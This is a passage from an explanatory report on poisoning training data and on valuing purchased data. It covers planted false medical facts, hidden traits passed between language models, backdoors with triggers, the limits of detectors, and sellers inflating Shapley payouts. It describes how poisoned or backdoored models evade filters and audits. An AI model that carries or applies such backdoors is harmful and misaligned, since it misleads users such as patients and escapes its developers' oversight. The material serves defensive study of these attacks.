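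### False medical facts

An attacker can also poison a model without a trigger, by teaching it falsehoods. In January 2025, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team at NYU Langone published a study of this in *Nature Medicine*. They altered the Pile, a widely used public collection of training text. According to TechSpot, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of three medical topics with false articles written by GPT-3.5. The resulting models gave more harmful answers on the targeted topic and on unrelated medical subjects.

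The team then tested less poisoned data. Replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation raised the amount of harmful content by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The effect is much smaller than that of a successful backdoor, but it needs no trigger, so it can reach any patient or doctor who asks the model a question.

The standard medical benchmarks did not reveal which models had been trained on the false articles. The team instead checked each answer against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and other medical entities. This caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives a precision of 81.3% for this check, so nearly one in five flagged answers was not harmful.

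### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A false article contains errors that an expert could spot, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a trait from data that contains no reference to it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered the output to keep only numbers in a fixed format, then fine-tuned a "student" model on it. After this training, the student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before.

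The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote computer code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. It occurred even when the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers, and the researchers kept only correct and harmless examples of its reasoning. They tried to find the hidden traits by having a language model classify the data and by reading many examples themselves, but neither approach worked reliably.

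A student usually picked up the trait only if it had the same base model as the teacher. Data from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected GPT-4.1 nano students but not students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher.

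*Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Nature Asia notes that the traits were simple and that nobody yet understands the mechanism. Other researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. Its experiments use downloadable models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so they are only indirect evidence about the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect.

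A buyer cannot protect itself just by refusing text written by a relative of its own model, because preferences can also transfer between models that do not share a base model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced sets of short, ordinary-looking answers to everyday requests that gave a model trained on them a favourable view of a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. Answers written by Google's Gemma 3 also changed the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

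Unlike the attack by Souly and colleagues, the strength of their attack depended on the percentage of poisoned records, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This helps large buyers, because a seller that supplied a small part of a buyer's fine-tuning data could probably achieve little with the attack, although a sole supplier could achieve a great deal.

### Whether any paid seller has done this

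There appears to be no public case of a paid seller planting a backdoor or a hidden trait in AI training data. In all of the experiments above, the researchers poisoned the data themselves. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, and a company that found one would have little reason to announce it.

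Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack less than that of poisoning web pages. The spam in Scale AI's work for Google suggests that infiltration would not be difficult. The contributors who submitted the spam wanted wages, but a saboteur could have got in the same way.

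*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes how a malicious seller could exploit developers' competition on benchmarks. Developers have a reason to accept training data they expect to raise their scores, and data that does raise them can also contain a backdoor.

Some people outside the data trade poison training data deliberately. Poison Fountain, a project by opponents of AI, offers corrupted text for web crawlers to collect. Its contributors want to damage models and do not charge for the text, so payment is unlikely to influence them.

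### Finding records that stand out

Most methods of detecting poisoned records assume that a model trained on them processes them differently from clean ones. Each layer of a neural network turns a record into a list of numbers, called the record's representation or activations. Two records that look alike to a person may have quite different representations if the model has learned to respond to a trigger in one of them.

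The method called spectral signatures uses these representations as follows:

1. Train a model on all of the data, including any poison.
2. Take the records with one label, such as "healthy", and compute the representation *r* of each.
3. Subtract the average representation *m* from each one.
4. Find the direction *v* along which the results vary most. Mathematically, *v* is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
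5. Give each record the score ((*r* − *m*) · *v*)², which is large if the record lies far from the average in that direction.
6. Remove the records with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose clean records vary most along a direction related to age, where their variance is 2. Clean records have a variance of only 1 along the direction that separates them from poisoned records, but the trigger moves a poisoned record 6 units in that direction. If a fraction *p* of the records is poisoned, the variance of all records in that direction becomes 1 + 36*p*(1 − *p*).

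When 5% of the records are poisoned, the variance along the poison direction is 2.7, so the method finds that direction. Poisoned records score about 33 on average and clean ones about 1. With 0.5% poison the variance is only 1.2, so the method finds the age direction instead and removes the oldest and youngest patients. Many of them would come from clinic 3, the honest clinic in the mining town. In this example, the method fails when less than about 3% of the records are poisoned. For the method to detect 250 poisoned records in a million, they would have to lie more than 60 units from the clean ones.

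Activation clustering starts from the same representations. The buyer takes the records with one label, compresses each record's activations to a few numbers, and has an algorithm sort the records into two groups. If the label contains only clean records, the groups should be similar in size. If the operator of clinics 9 and 10 has marked sick patients healthy, their records may form a small group, which the buyer can inspect or discard. But clean records can also split unevenly, for example because miners differ from everyone else, and an algorithm that has to make two groups may fail to separate a handful of poisoned records from the rest.

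Neither method transfers easily to the data that language-model developers buy. Essays and chat transcripts, unlike patient records, usually have no labels, so the buyer has to search the whole collection at once, where natural variation is much greater.

### Tracing a model's behaviour back to a record

A buyer can also look for records with an unusual effect on the model. The direct test is to train the model with and without a record and compare the results, but nobody can afford to do that for every record. Influence functions estimate the difference without retraining, as *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains. For a record *z* and some output *f* of the model, the estimated effect of giving *z* slightly more weight in training is

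−∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the model's error on *z*, which determines how training on *z* moves the parameters. ∇*f* measures how the output responds when the parameters move. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the total training error curves around the current parameters, and its inverse corrects for the influence of all the other records. For a model with a billion parameters, *H* has a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers approximate it. Some leave it out and compare only the two gradients. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) describes this as the more practical choice for large models.

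According to the same paper, this should work because unsafe records should have a disproportionate influence on unsafe outputs. The buyer therefore needs an unsafe output to start from. If the hospital's model misses an obvious cancer, the staff can estimate which records pushed it towards that answer, which may lead them to clinics 9 and 10. Before such a failure they have nothing to trace, because they don't know the trigger, so influence estimates are more useful for investigating an attack than for screening a purchase.

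### When the reference set is contaminated

Many defences avoid some of these problems by comparing purchased data with a trusted reference set. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five of these defences with some bad records in the reference set. The experiments used small image collections, and the defences are now several years old.

| Defence | Bad records in the reference set | Result with a clean set | Result with the contaminated set |
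|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector, which looks for poisoned images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% of poison caught | 3.1% caught |
| MNTD, which judges whether a model has a backdoor | 10 of 1,000 | Score of 99.9 (50 is chance) | 62.8 |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% attack success | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% attack success | 62.7% |
| MW-Net, which trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% |

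A single poisoned image was enough to defeat Frequency Detector, then a leading method. Zeng and colleagues write that less than 1% poison sharply weakens the defences, but their figures strictly support this only for I-BAU, at 0.8%. The figures for the other defences range from 1% to 20%. In the hospital's reference set of 500 records, 0.8% would be four records.

The hospital made its own reference records, so a saboteur would need help from inside. A buyer without such records has to choose some of the purchased data to trust, and Zeng and colleagues found that people are bad at this. Human inspectors did well when the attacker had changed labels, though they still missed many cases, but they did little better than chance when the attacker had altered only the images.

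Zeng and colleagues proposed Meta-Sift, which chooses reference records automatically. It searches for a way to split the data so that a model trained on the first part does as badly as possible on the second, on the theory that the poison will collect in the second part. It then takes the reference records from the first part. In their tests, it picked only clean records under a wide range of attacks. But it relies on poison being statistically different from clean data, and an attacker can try to hide that difference.

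### Filters on language-model data

Developers who collect text from the web already filter it for quality, and those filters sometimes remove poisoned text too. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier rated all of an attack's poisoned text as low quality, though the researchers had not tried to disguise it.

Quality filters can miss poison that reads well. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran text from Poison Fountain through the classifier used to build DCLM-baseline, a large public training set. The classifier rated 42.6% of the corrupted text good enough to keep, against 11.2% of real English web pages. The study also compared three published sets of poisoned text with their clean counterparts. The shares of poisoned and clean text that survived filtering never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some comparisons more of the poison survived.

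Other filters look for text that a language model predicts poorly, because an odd trigger word in an ordinary sentence raises the sentence's perplexity. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested this kind of filter on poisoned benchmark questions. The poisoned questions had lower perplexity than the clean ones, so a filter set to flag 5% of clean questions caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones in one task and none where the trigger was a meaning rather than a particular word.

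A second filter in that study flagged examples on which a partly trained model made large errors. It did even worse, because the model made smaller errors on poisoned examples than on nearly all of the clean ones. Removing the examples with the smallest errors would have worked extremely well, and Zeng and colleagues had noted in 2022 that most backdoors in image data produce this pattern. But a buyer has to choose whether to remove the examples with the largest or smallest errors before knowing the attack. Removing both groups discards twice as much clean data, and an attacker who knows the rule can design poisoned examples that produce mid-sized errors.

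Draganov and colleagues ran the hardest test, trying 11 defences against their own attack. Their two main filters, one that looks for unusual word frequencies and one that asks a language model to judge each record, both caught every poisoned record in a published dataset with a conspicuous trigger word. On the new attack, neither caught more than 6%, about the rate at which they flagged clean records. Giving the language model a full description of the attack, including the subject it promoted, helped only a little, raising the share of poisoned records it caught from between 0.1% and 1.2% to between 1.4% and 5.8%, depending on the subject.

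The attack also survived spectral signatures and activation clustering. The researchers measured its success by asking the trained model for its favourite thing of some kind. Catholicism appeared in 66% of GPT-4.1 Mini's answers after they removed a random tenth of the data, 72% after spectral signatures and 56% after activation clustering. Using another model to rewrite every answer in the training data reduced the figure to 32%. A classifier trained on samples of the poison stopped one of the four attacks.

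The main datasets in this study consisted entirely of poisoned records. Spectral signatures and clustering detect a minority that differs from the rest, and these datasets had no such minority. Their failure here is weak evidence of how they would perform with one dishonest seller among many. The judge's failure is more worrying, because the judge examined the records' content and had been told what to look for.

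Detectors for pairs of images and captions have done better. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that its filter caught at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 collections of such data, while three rival filters caught 47%, 37% and 7% on average.

### 250 poisoned records in a million

False alarms are a bigger problem here than in detecting machine-written text, because poison can be much rarer. Suppose a buyer has a million records, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector that catches 99% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It flags about 248 poisoned records and 10,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged record in 41 is poisoned. The two or three poisoned records it misses remain in the data.

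The value of this result depends on what the buyer does with the flags. A buyer that discards every flagged record loses 1% of its data and keeps far fewer than 100 poisoned documents, the number that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who expected the filter would have to plant 25,000 records to get 250 past it. But if the buyer refuses to pay for flagged records, or accuses the people who supplied them, about 10,000 of those decisions will be wrong.

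The buyer can do better by counting flags for each seller. If the million records came from 1,000 sellers with 1,000 records each, an honest seller will have about 10 flagged records, give or take three. A single seller who planted all of the poison will have about 255. The saboteur can avoid standing out by spreading the poison over 100 false identities. Each account then has about 12 flags, which many honest sellers will also reach by chance.

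A 99% detection rate is an optimistic assumption. At TraceGuard's minimum of 90%, 25 poisoned records would remain, and at the 6% that Draganov and colleagues measured, 235 would. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch almost everything because an attack needs so little poison. The calculation also assumes that the detector misses records at random, but an attacker with access to a similar detector can test the poison first and submit only what passes.

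### Can a backdoor be told from an ordinary feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that detection has a more basic limit. It cannot distinguish a trigger from a useful feature without some assumption about what clean data looks like or how attackers behave, because both are patterns that a model has learned to associate with an answer.

In one image-recognition experiment, researchers pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged, so every picture was still labelled correctly. Models trained on this data tended to classify other pictures as cats when someone in them wore a hat. To catch the altered pictures, a filter would have to remove plausible photographs of cats in hats. Some triggers also occur in data that no attacker has altered. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on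 the widely used ImageNet collection classify it as a tennis ball, whatever else the picture shows.

Every defence relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned records have distinctive representations, but researchers have built attacks that avoid producing them. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples do not improve the model's performance on clean ones.

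The argument does not rule out detection, and Khaddaj and colleagues went on to propose a detector based on a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average performance on examples with a given feature when exactly *k* such examples are in its training data. The feature's strength at *k* is *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*), the gain from one more example. For example, one more picture of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise that breed a good deal, while one more picture of the sky changes almost nothing.

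A model ignores a backdoor's trigger when it has seen no poisoned examples and obeys it when it has seen them all, so a working backdoor must be strong at some point in between. If a natural feature is even stronger, an attacker could use it as the trigger instead. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore see no reason for a defence to treat the two differently.

To estimate the strength of features, they trained 100,000 small models, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in the CIFAR-10 collection, and recorded which images each model had seen. They then removed the images that seemed to carry the strongest feature and trained a new model. The table gives the new model's accuracy on test images that contain the trigger, in four of their eight experiments. An undefended model scored about 87% on test images without the trigger.

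| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of images poisoned, labels changed | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| 5% poisoned, labels changed | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| 5% poisoned, labels unchanged | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| 10% poisoned, labels unchanged, simpler variant | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

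Activation clustering hardly helped, and spectral signatures worked mainly where the labels were unchanged. Inverse self-paced learning, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones, did about as well as the new method in most experiments and didn't need 100,000 models.

The researchers also relied on knowledge that a real buyer would lack when they tested the new method. It failed at first in the second experiment, and they found the cause by examining how the model responded to the poisoned images, which they could identify because they had planted them. They also removed 20% of the images in that experiment instead of the usual 10%, because they knew more of them were poisoned.

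Other researchers have looked for signs of tampering itself. *EX-RAY* (2021), which predates Khaddaj and colleagues' argument, tried to distinguish injected backdoors from natural features by examining a model's internal features. Their argument implies that any such test must also assume something about how injected backdoors differ. Another option is to train so that no small group of records can change the result, without trying to identify the poisoned ones. This also assumes that the model can do well without features that appear in only a few records.

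The argument leaves out that a data buyer knows who sold each record. If every cat in a hat comes from one seller, the buyer can ask why. It should ask before it refuses to pay, because an honest seller can also be the only source of some kind of record, as clinic 3 is for patients with damaged lungs.

### Testing the finished model

If the records look clean, the buyer can still examine the model it trained on them. Draganov and colleagues tried several audits. In one, they asked the model directly about its preferences and had another model judge the answers. This flagged the poisoned models in every test, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Direct questioning did much worse when the researchers made the preference depend on a trigger.

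A buyer can also search the model for the trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026) compares methods for doing this. In one of its test cases, the trigger is the topic of the prompt, such as a particular person or company, so the prompt contains no suspicious word for a search to recover.

In theory, testing can't detect some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one but misclassifies inputs altered with a secret key. Checking that the trainer followed the agreed procedure doesn't help, because the trainer can hide the backdoor in the random numbers that training uses. This result applies to buyers who pay someone else to train a model, but not to those who only buy records, because a seller of records controls neither the training procedure nor its random numbers. Sellers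 of model updates are an intermediate case because they do part of the training.

Hu and colleagues recommend that developers also watch what the deployed model does. An agent with their backdoor eventually has to run the attacker's command, so the operator can restrict its commands or have a person approve risky ones. This would not help the hospital, because its model does harm by answering "no cancer", which is also the correct answer for most patients.

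## Measuring what each seller's data contributes, and how sellers inflate the measure

A buyer can also measure how much each seller's data improves the model, which researchers call data valuation. The buyer can use the results to divide payment among sellers and to identify those whose data is useless or harmful, but sellers can try to inflate their scores.

Most methods value any group of sellers *S* in the same way. The buyer trains a model on that group's data alone and tests it on the trusted reference set. The group's value, *v*(*S*), is the improvement in test performance over having bought nothing. The methods differ in which groups they compare.

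### Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values

Leave-one-out valuation measures how much value is lost when one seller is removed from the full set *N*, so seller *i* is worth *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*). With ten clinics, the hospital has to train only 11 models. The method undervalues sellers whose data overlaps. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, point out that if two sellers offer identical data, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a value of zero however useful the data is.

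The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from any joint effort, avoids this problem. Imagine that the sellers join one at a time, and credit each with the improvement at the moment it joins. A seller's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of joining. With *n* sellers,

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

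The sum runs over every group *S* that excludes *i*, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*. This is the only rule under which the values add up to *v*(*N*), sellers who contribute equally to every group get equal values, a seller who never contributes anything gets zero, and values measured on two separate tests can be added together.

The Banzhaf value uses the same improvements but gives every group *S* the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so the values need not add up to *v*(*N*).

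Suppose the hospital buys data from clinics 1, 2 and 9, and clinic 9's operator has marked sick patients healthy and healthy ones sick. In this invented example, data from clinic 1 or clinic 2 alone raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, and data from both raises it by 14. Clinic 9's data alone lowers accuracy by 4 points. Combining it with data from either honest clinic raises accuracy by 6 points, and using data from all three raises it by 11.

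| Method | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 | Clinic 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 5 | 5 | −3 | 7 |
| Shapley | 7.33 | 7.33 | −3.67 | 11 |
| Banzhaf | 7.25 | 7.25 | −3.75 | 10.75 |

Clinic 9 joins first in two of the six orders and second in two more, and the hospital loses 4 points each time. In the other two orders it joins third, and the hospital loses 3 points. The average change is −3.67 points.

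The Shapley and Banzhaf values are slow to compute because the number of groups doubles with each new seller. Ten sellers form 1,024 groups and 30 form more than a billion, and each group needs its own model. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) reports that the full calculation took 0.28 seconds for 10 participants and more than nine minutes for 20, even on a toy problem that needed no training.

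Buyers can instead average over a random sample of orders. Agarwal and colleagues prove how large the sample must be for a given accuracy. Their formula requires about 74,000 orders, or more than 7 million training runs, to estimate the values of 100 sellers to within 5% of the largest possible total with 95% confidence. That many runs is feasible for a small model trained on patient records, but the developer of a large language model would have to use approximations that need less computation, such as influence functions.

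### What a low value can and cannot reveal

Swapped labels are the easiest kind of bad data to detect this way, because they make the model worse on the questions the buyer tests. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) notes that mislabelled records usually degrade a model and so tend to receive negative scores. Invented records that carry no information should score near zero, but so will honest records that repeat what other sellers have supplied.

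*Data Measurements for Decentralized Data Markets* (Lu, Mohammadi Amiri and Raskar, 2024) tested whether measures that need less computation fall when data is damaged. These measures compare a seller's images with the buyer's without training a model. The buyer held 100 clean photographs, and each seller held 10,000 photographs with one of 19 kinds of damage, such as blur or noise, at one of five levels. Seven of the eight measures fell as the damage got worse, steeply for heavy noise and only gradually for changes in brightness or colour. The results show a trend but not a detection rate, because the researchers set no cut-off for rejecting a seller and did not mix damaged images with clean ones. The measures also ignore labels, so clinic 9's swapped diagnoses would not affect them.

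Honest sellers also get low values. Clinic 3's records of miners may not improve accuracy on the hospital's own 500 patients, few of whom are miners. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) reports that Shapley values can move when the reference set contains noise or covers too few borderline cases, even when its records come from the same population as the sellers' records. A small reference set also makes the values less precise. An accuracy of 90% measured on 500 records has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Testing every model on the same records cancels some of this error, but the hospital would still struggle to tell a clinic that adds half a point from one that subtracts half a point.

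### Selling the same data twice

Agarwal and colleagues show that a seller can easily inflate its Shapley value by entering the same data under several names. Suppose sellers A and B hold the same data, and either copy alone is worth 1. Whoever joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets one half. If A enters its copy again under a second name, each of the three accounts joins first in a third of the orders and gets one third, so A collects two thirds. The model is no better, and A's extra sixth comes out of B's pay. With *m* accounts, A would collect *m*/(*m* + 1), or ten elevenths with ten.

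Han and colleagues explain why copying data also works when the sellers' data only partly overlaps. They assume diminishing returns, meaning that data helps a small group more than a large one. In their example, a seller adds 3 when it joins first, 2 on average when it joins second and 1 when it joins third, so its Shapley value is 2. If the seller enters a copy under another account, the first of its two accounts is likely to join earlier, when its data adds more, and the second adds nothing. The chances that zero, one or two other sellers have already joined change from one third each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which raises the seller's total to 2.33. A second copy raises it to 2.5. Further copies bring the total closer to 3, the worth of the data on its own, but each adds less than the one before.

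Experiments confirmed this on a table of forest records and two image collections, with three to five honest sellers and one cheat. In every setting, the cheat's share of the Shapley payout grew as it added copies.

### What the remedies cost honest sellers

Agarwal and colleagues propose paying less for data that resembles other sellers' data. They compute a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of sellers, add up a seller's similarities to all the others, and multiply that seller's Shapley value by *e* to the power of minus λ times the sum. A larger λ means a harsher penalty. At λ = 1, A's total falls from 0.18 to 0.09 when it enters a copy, so A no longer gains by copying.

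But A and B also receive only 0.18 each, down from 0.5, when both are honest. A milder penalty does not remove the problem. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a penalty stops copying only if adding *c* exact copies reduces the pay for each account to at most 1/(*c* + 1) of what it was. One copy must therefore cut the pay for each account by at least half, and two honest sellers with identical data take the same cut. The smallest λ that works is ln 2, about 0.69.

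Other rules reduce the reward for copies without measuring similarity. Han and colleagues prove that, for data with diminishing returns, one copy leaves the cheat's total unchanged under the Banzhaf value and further copies reduce it. They also propose a "Robust Shapley value", which gives less weight to small groups, where copying has its effect. The table applies each rule to A and B, whose data is worth 1 in total.

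| Rule | Both honest, each gets | A enters twice, A's total | A enters twice, B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Robust Shapley | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Similarity penalty, λ = 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Similarity penalty, λ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The last column also shows what each of three honest sellers with identical data would receive, since the rules treat three accounts the same way whether they belong to three owners or two. Agarwal and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid this when accounts are anonymous. If the payments have to add up to 1, three identical accounts must get a third each, so A, who holds two of them, must get two thirds. Every remedy in the table therefore leaves part of the money unpaid. A broker that keeps the remainder profits when honest sellers' data overlaps.

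The Banzhaf value's protection depends on the buyer leaving that money unpaid. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, warn that rescaling Banzhaf values can change whether cheating pays. In the example, the three accounts get a quarter each, but if the buyer scales these payments up to total 1, each gets a third and A's two accounts again get two thirds.

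These results also apply to a seller that copies its own data. Suppose that A is the only genuine seller and C, who has no data, obtains a copy of A's. Under Shapley or Banzhaf, A's pay falls from 1 to one half and C gets the other half. Leave-one-out pays neither of them, so a rival could eliminate A's income by copying its data.

Among honest sellers, the similarity penalty takes the most from those whose data resembles other sellers' data. If every pair of the ten clinics has a similarity of 0.5, each clinic's similarities sum to 4.5, and even at λ = 0.69 the penalty takes about 96% of its pay. Sellers with unusual data, such as clinic 3, would lose least, whereas they lose most when a buyer rejects records that look unlike its reference set. The Banzhaf value does not require the buyer to recognise a copy. Han and colleagues show that a cheating seller gains very little by slightly altering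 the copies, as long as the altered copies add little to one another.

Burnat and Davidson group similar records into clusters and calculate values for the clusters instead of the accounts. In their tests on artificial data, sellers who entered copies or near-copies under false names earned 1.74 times the honest amount under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times under the new method. The method still needs a rule for dividing each cluster's payment that does not reward extra accounts, because an equal split between accounts would give A its two thirds again. The buyer also has to choose how similar two records must be to share a cluster. A strict threshold misses disguised copies, while a loose one makes honest sellers with similar records share a single payment. The experiments covered only payments, and copies still count several times if the buyer trains its final model on everything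 submitted.

### Splitting data instead of copying it

A seller can gain by splitting its data between accounts, without copying anything. In Burnat and Davidson's example, the data of sellers A and B is worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each seller gets half. A then divides its data between two accounts, and the model needs the data from all three accounts. Each account gets a third, so A gets two thirds. Data of this kind does occur. For example, one seller may own both halves of a set of translations, or examples of two rare categories that are useful only together.

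Comparing records won't catch this, because the two accounts hold different data. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can pay exact Shapley values to the accounts that sellers register and also make false names unprofitable. Under the unscaled Banzhaf value, A gains nothing from two accounts and loses from three or more. A buyer who doesn't use it needs evidence about the accounts themselves, such as identity checks, or a cost for opening them. In this example and the copying one, a second account earns A an extra sixth of the data's worth and a third account another twelfth, so a cost of more than a sixth per extra account would remove the incentive.

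### Decoy queries for sellers who measure their own data

Sellers usually hold data back until they are paid, so Lu and colleagues have them take the measurements themselves. The buyer uses a public image model to convert its reference images into lists of numbers, then finds the ten directions in which the lists vary most. It sends these directions to each seller as a query, and the seller returns measurements of how its own data varies along them. The buyer uses the replies to calculate how relevant and how diverse each seller's data is.

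A dishonest seller could inflate the figures it returns. To deter this, the buyer mixes the real query with decoys computed from unrelated data or random directions. The seller does not know which query is real, so if it inflates every answer, it will also score highly on the decoys, and the buyer can discount its answers.

The method works only if honest sellers score much higher on the real query than on decoys. Lu and colleagues compared scores on the real query with scores on decoys drawn from 19 unrelated image collections.

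| Measure | Real score ÷ median decoy score | Real score ÷ decoy score at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap (relevance) | 2.88 | 1.64 |
| Cosine similarity (relevance) | 2.97 | 1.25 |
| Vendi score (diversity) | 2.20 | 1.64 |
| Volume (diversity) | 1.39 | 1.24 |
| Distance between averages (relevance) | 1.02 | 0.89 |

Volume, roughly how much space a seller's data fills, has one of the smaller gaps, so it is among the harder measures to protect. It is also the one buyers would most want to protect, because it was the best predictor of how well a model trained on the seller's data would perform, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.54 depending on the task. No seller in the experiment cheated, so the figures describe honest answers and don't measure how many liars a buyer would catch. A seller that recognises the decoys, for example because they come from well-known public collections,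 could inflate only the real answer.

Decoys require little computation from honest sellers. Because the buyer measures each seller separately, overlap with other sellers does not reduce a seller's score, but two accounts that offer the same data also both receive full scores. An honest seller with a very broad collection might score well on decoys too and be mistaken for a cheat.

Within a single seller's data, volume penalises copies because it counts near-identical records as one. The other measures barely changed until the duplication became extreme, as when 10,000 images contained only 50 different ones, so a seller could pad its data heavily with little effect on those measures.

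### Altering records to raise their score

Wang and colleagues showed that a seller can also raise its pay by making tiny changes to genuine records. In their scenario, a developer retrains its model periodically, keeps most of the old data, and pays for the 100 training records with the most influence on each test example. The cheating seller supplied about 1% of the data in most of the image experiments.

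In the first attack, the cheat collects data similar to the developer's, trains its own imitation models, and adjusts its images until they have more influence on those models. This raised its share of the payments to between 2.1 and 4.6 times the honest level. In the second, the cheat only needs to query the developer's existing model. It alters each image until the model is less sure of the correct label, then submits the image with that label. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so they earn more. The attack raised the cheat's share to between 1.9 and 6.4 times the honest level. A similar attack on a small text model raised it by a factor of 2.6.

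The attacks worked against influence functions, a faster approximation called TRAK, and Shapley values for individual records, though the valuation method made some difference. Random changes of the same size had little effect, so a cheating seller has to choose its changes carefully. The attacks also rely on the next model resembling the last one, so they suit repeat suppliers better than one-time sellers. Wang and colleagues did not test any defences.

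*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) assumes an even weaker attacker. It studies attacks on scores that measure how much a model's answer on a record depends on having trained on that record. The attacker is a seller who works alone, changes only their own data, and does not know exactly how the buyer calculates the score. The most effective attack does not require knowing what the rest of the data looks like.

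### Cheating while the buyer calculates the value

When data stays with its owners, as with hospitals that cannot release records, the buyer needs their cooperation each time it trains a model on a different group of data blocks. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how an owner with several blocks can exploit this. A better model raises the owner's Shapley value if the owner supplies a larger share of the group's blocks than of all the blocks, and lowers it if that share is smaller. So the owner secretly uses all of its data in the first case and poisons its blocks in the second. The full model has already been trained by then, so its quality does not suffer.

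In 90 runs with three owners, one of them cheating, the attack raised the cheat's value by these amounts:

| Method | Owners hold different records | Owners hold different fields | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Banzhaf | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Shapley | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Beta Shapley, a variant with other weights | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

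The leave-one-out percentages are so large mainly because the honest values were close to zero. The attack also misled a buyer that used the values to choose data. In the first setting, a model trained on the two blocks with the highest Shapley values was 89.9% accurate without the attack and 83.5% with it.

Zheng and colleagues propose a defence called Truth-Shapley, which uses only groups in which each owner supplies all of its data or none. An owner's value rises with the quality of every model it helps train, so sabotaging a model costs it money. Their proof assumes that each owner believes its real data is the best it could supply. An owner that had seen the buyer's reference set could do better by training on those records instead. The zeros in the table largely follow from the design of the test, because the attack never gives a Truth-Shapley owner a reason to supply anything except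 its full data. A buyer that holds the records itself can run all the training and avoid this attack.

### Why a good score does not rule out a backdoor

All of these values come from tests on a reference set the buyer chose. A backdoor that doesn't change the model's answers on that set doesn't change *v*(*S*) for any group, so it cannot lower anyone's Shapley, Banzhaf or leave-one-out value. Clinic 9 can therefore hide 50 records with the scanner-code trigger among 950 excellent ones and still earn a high value and a large payment, because the good records raise accuracy.

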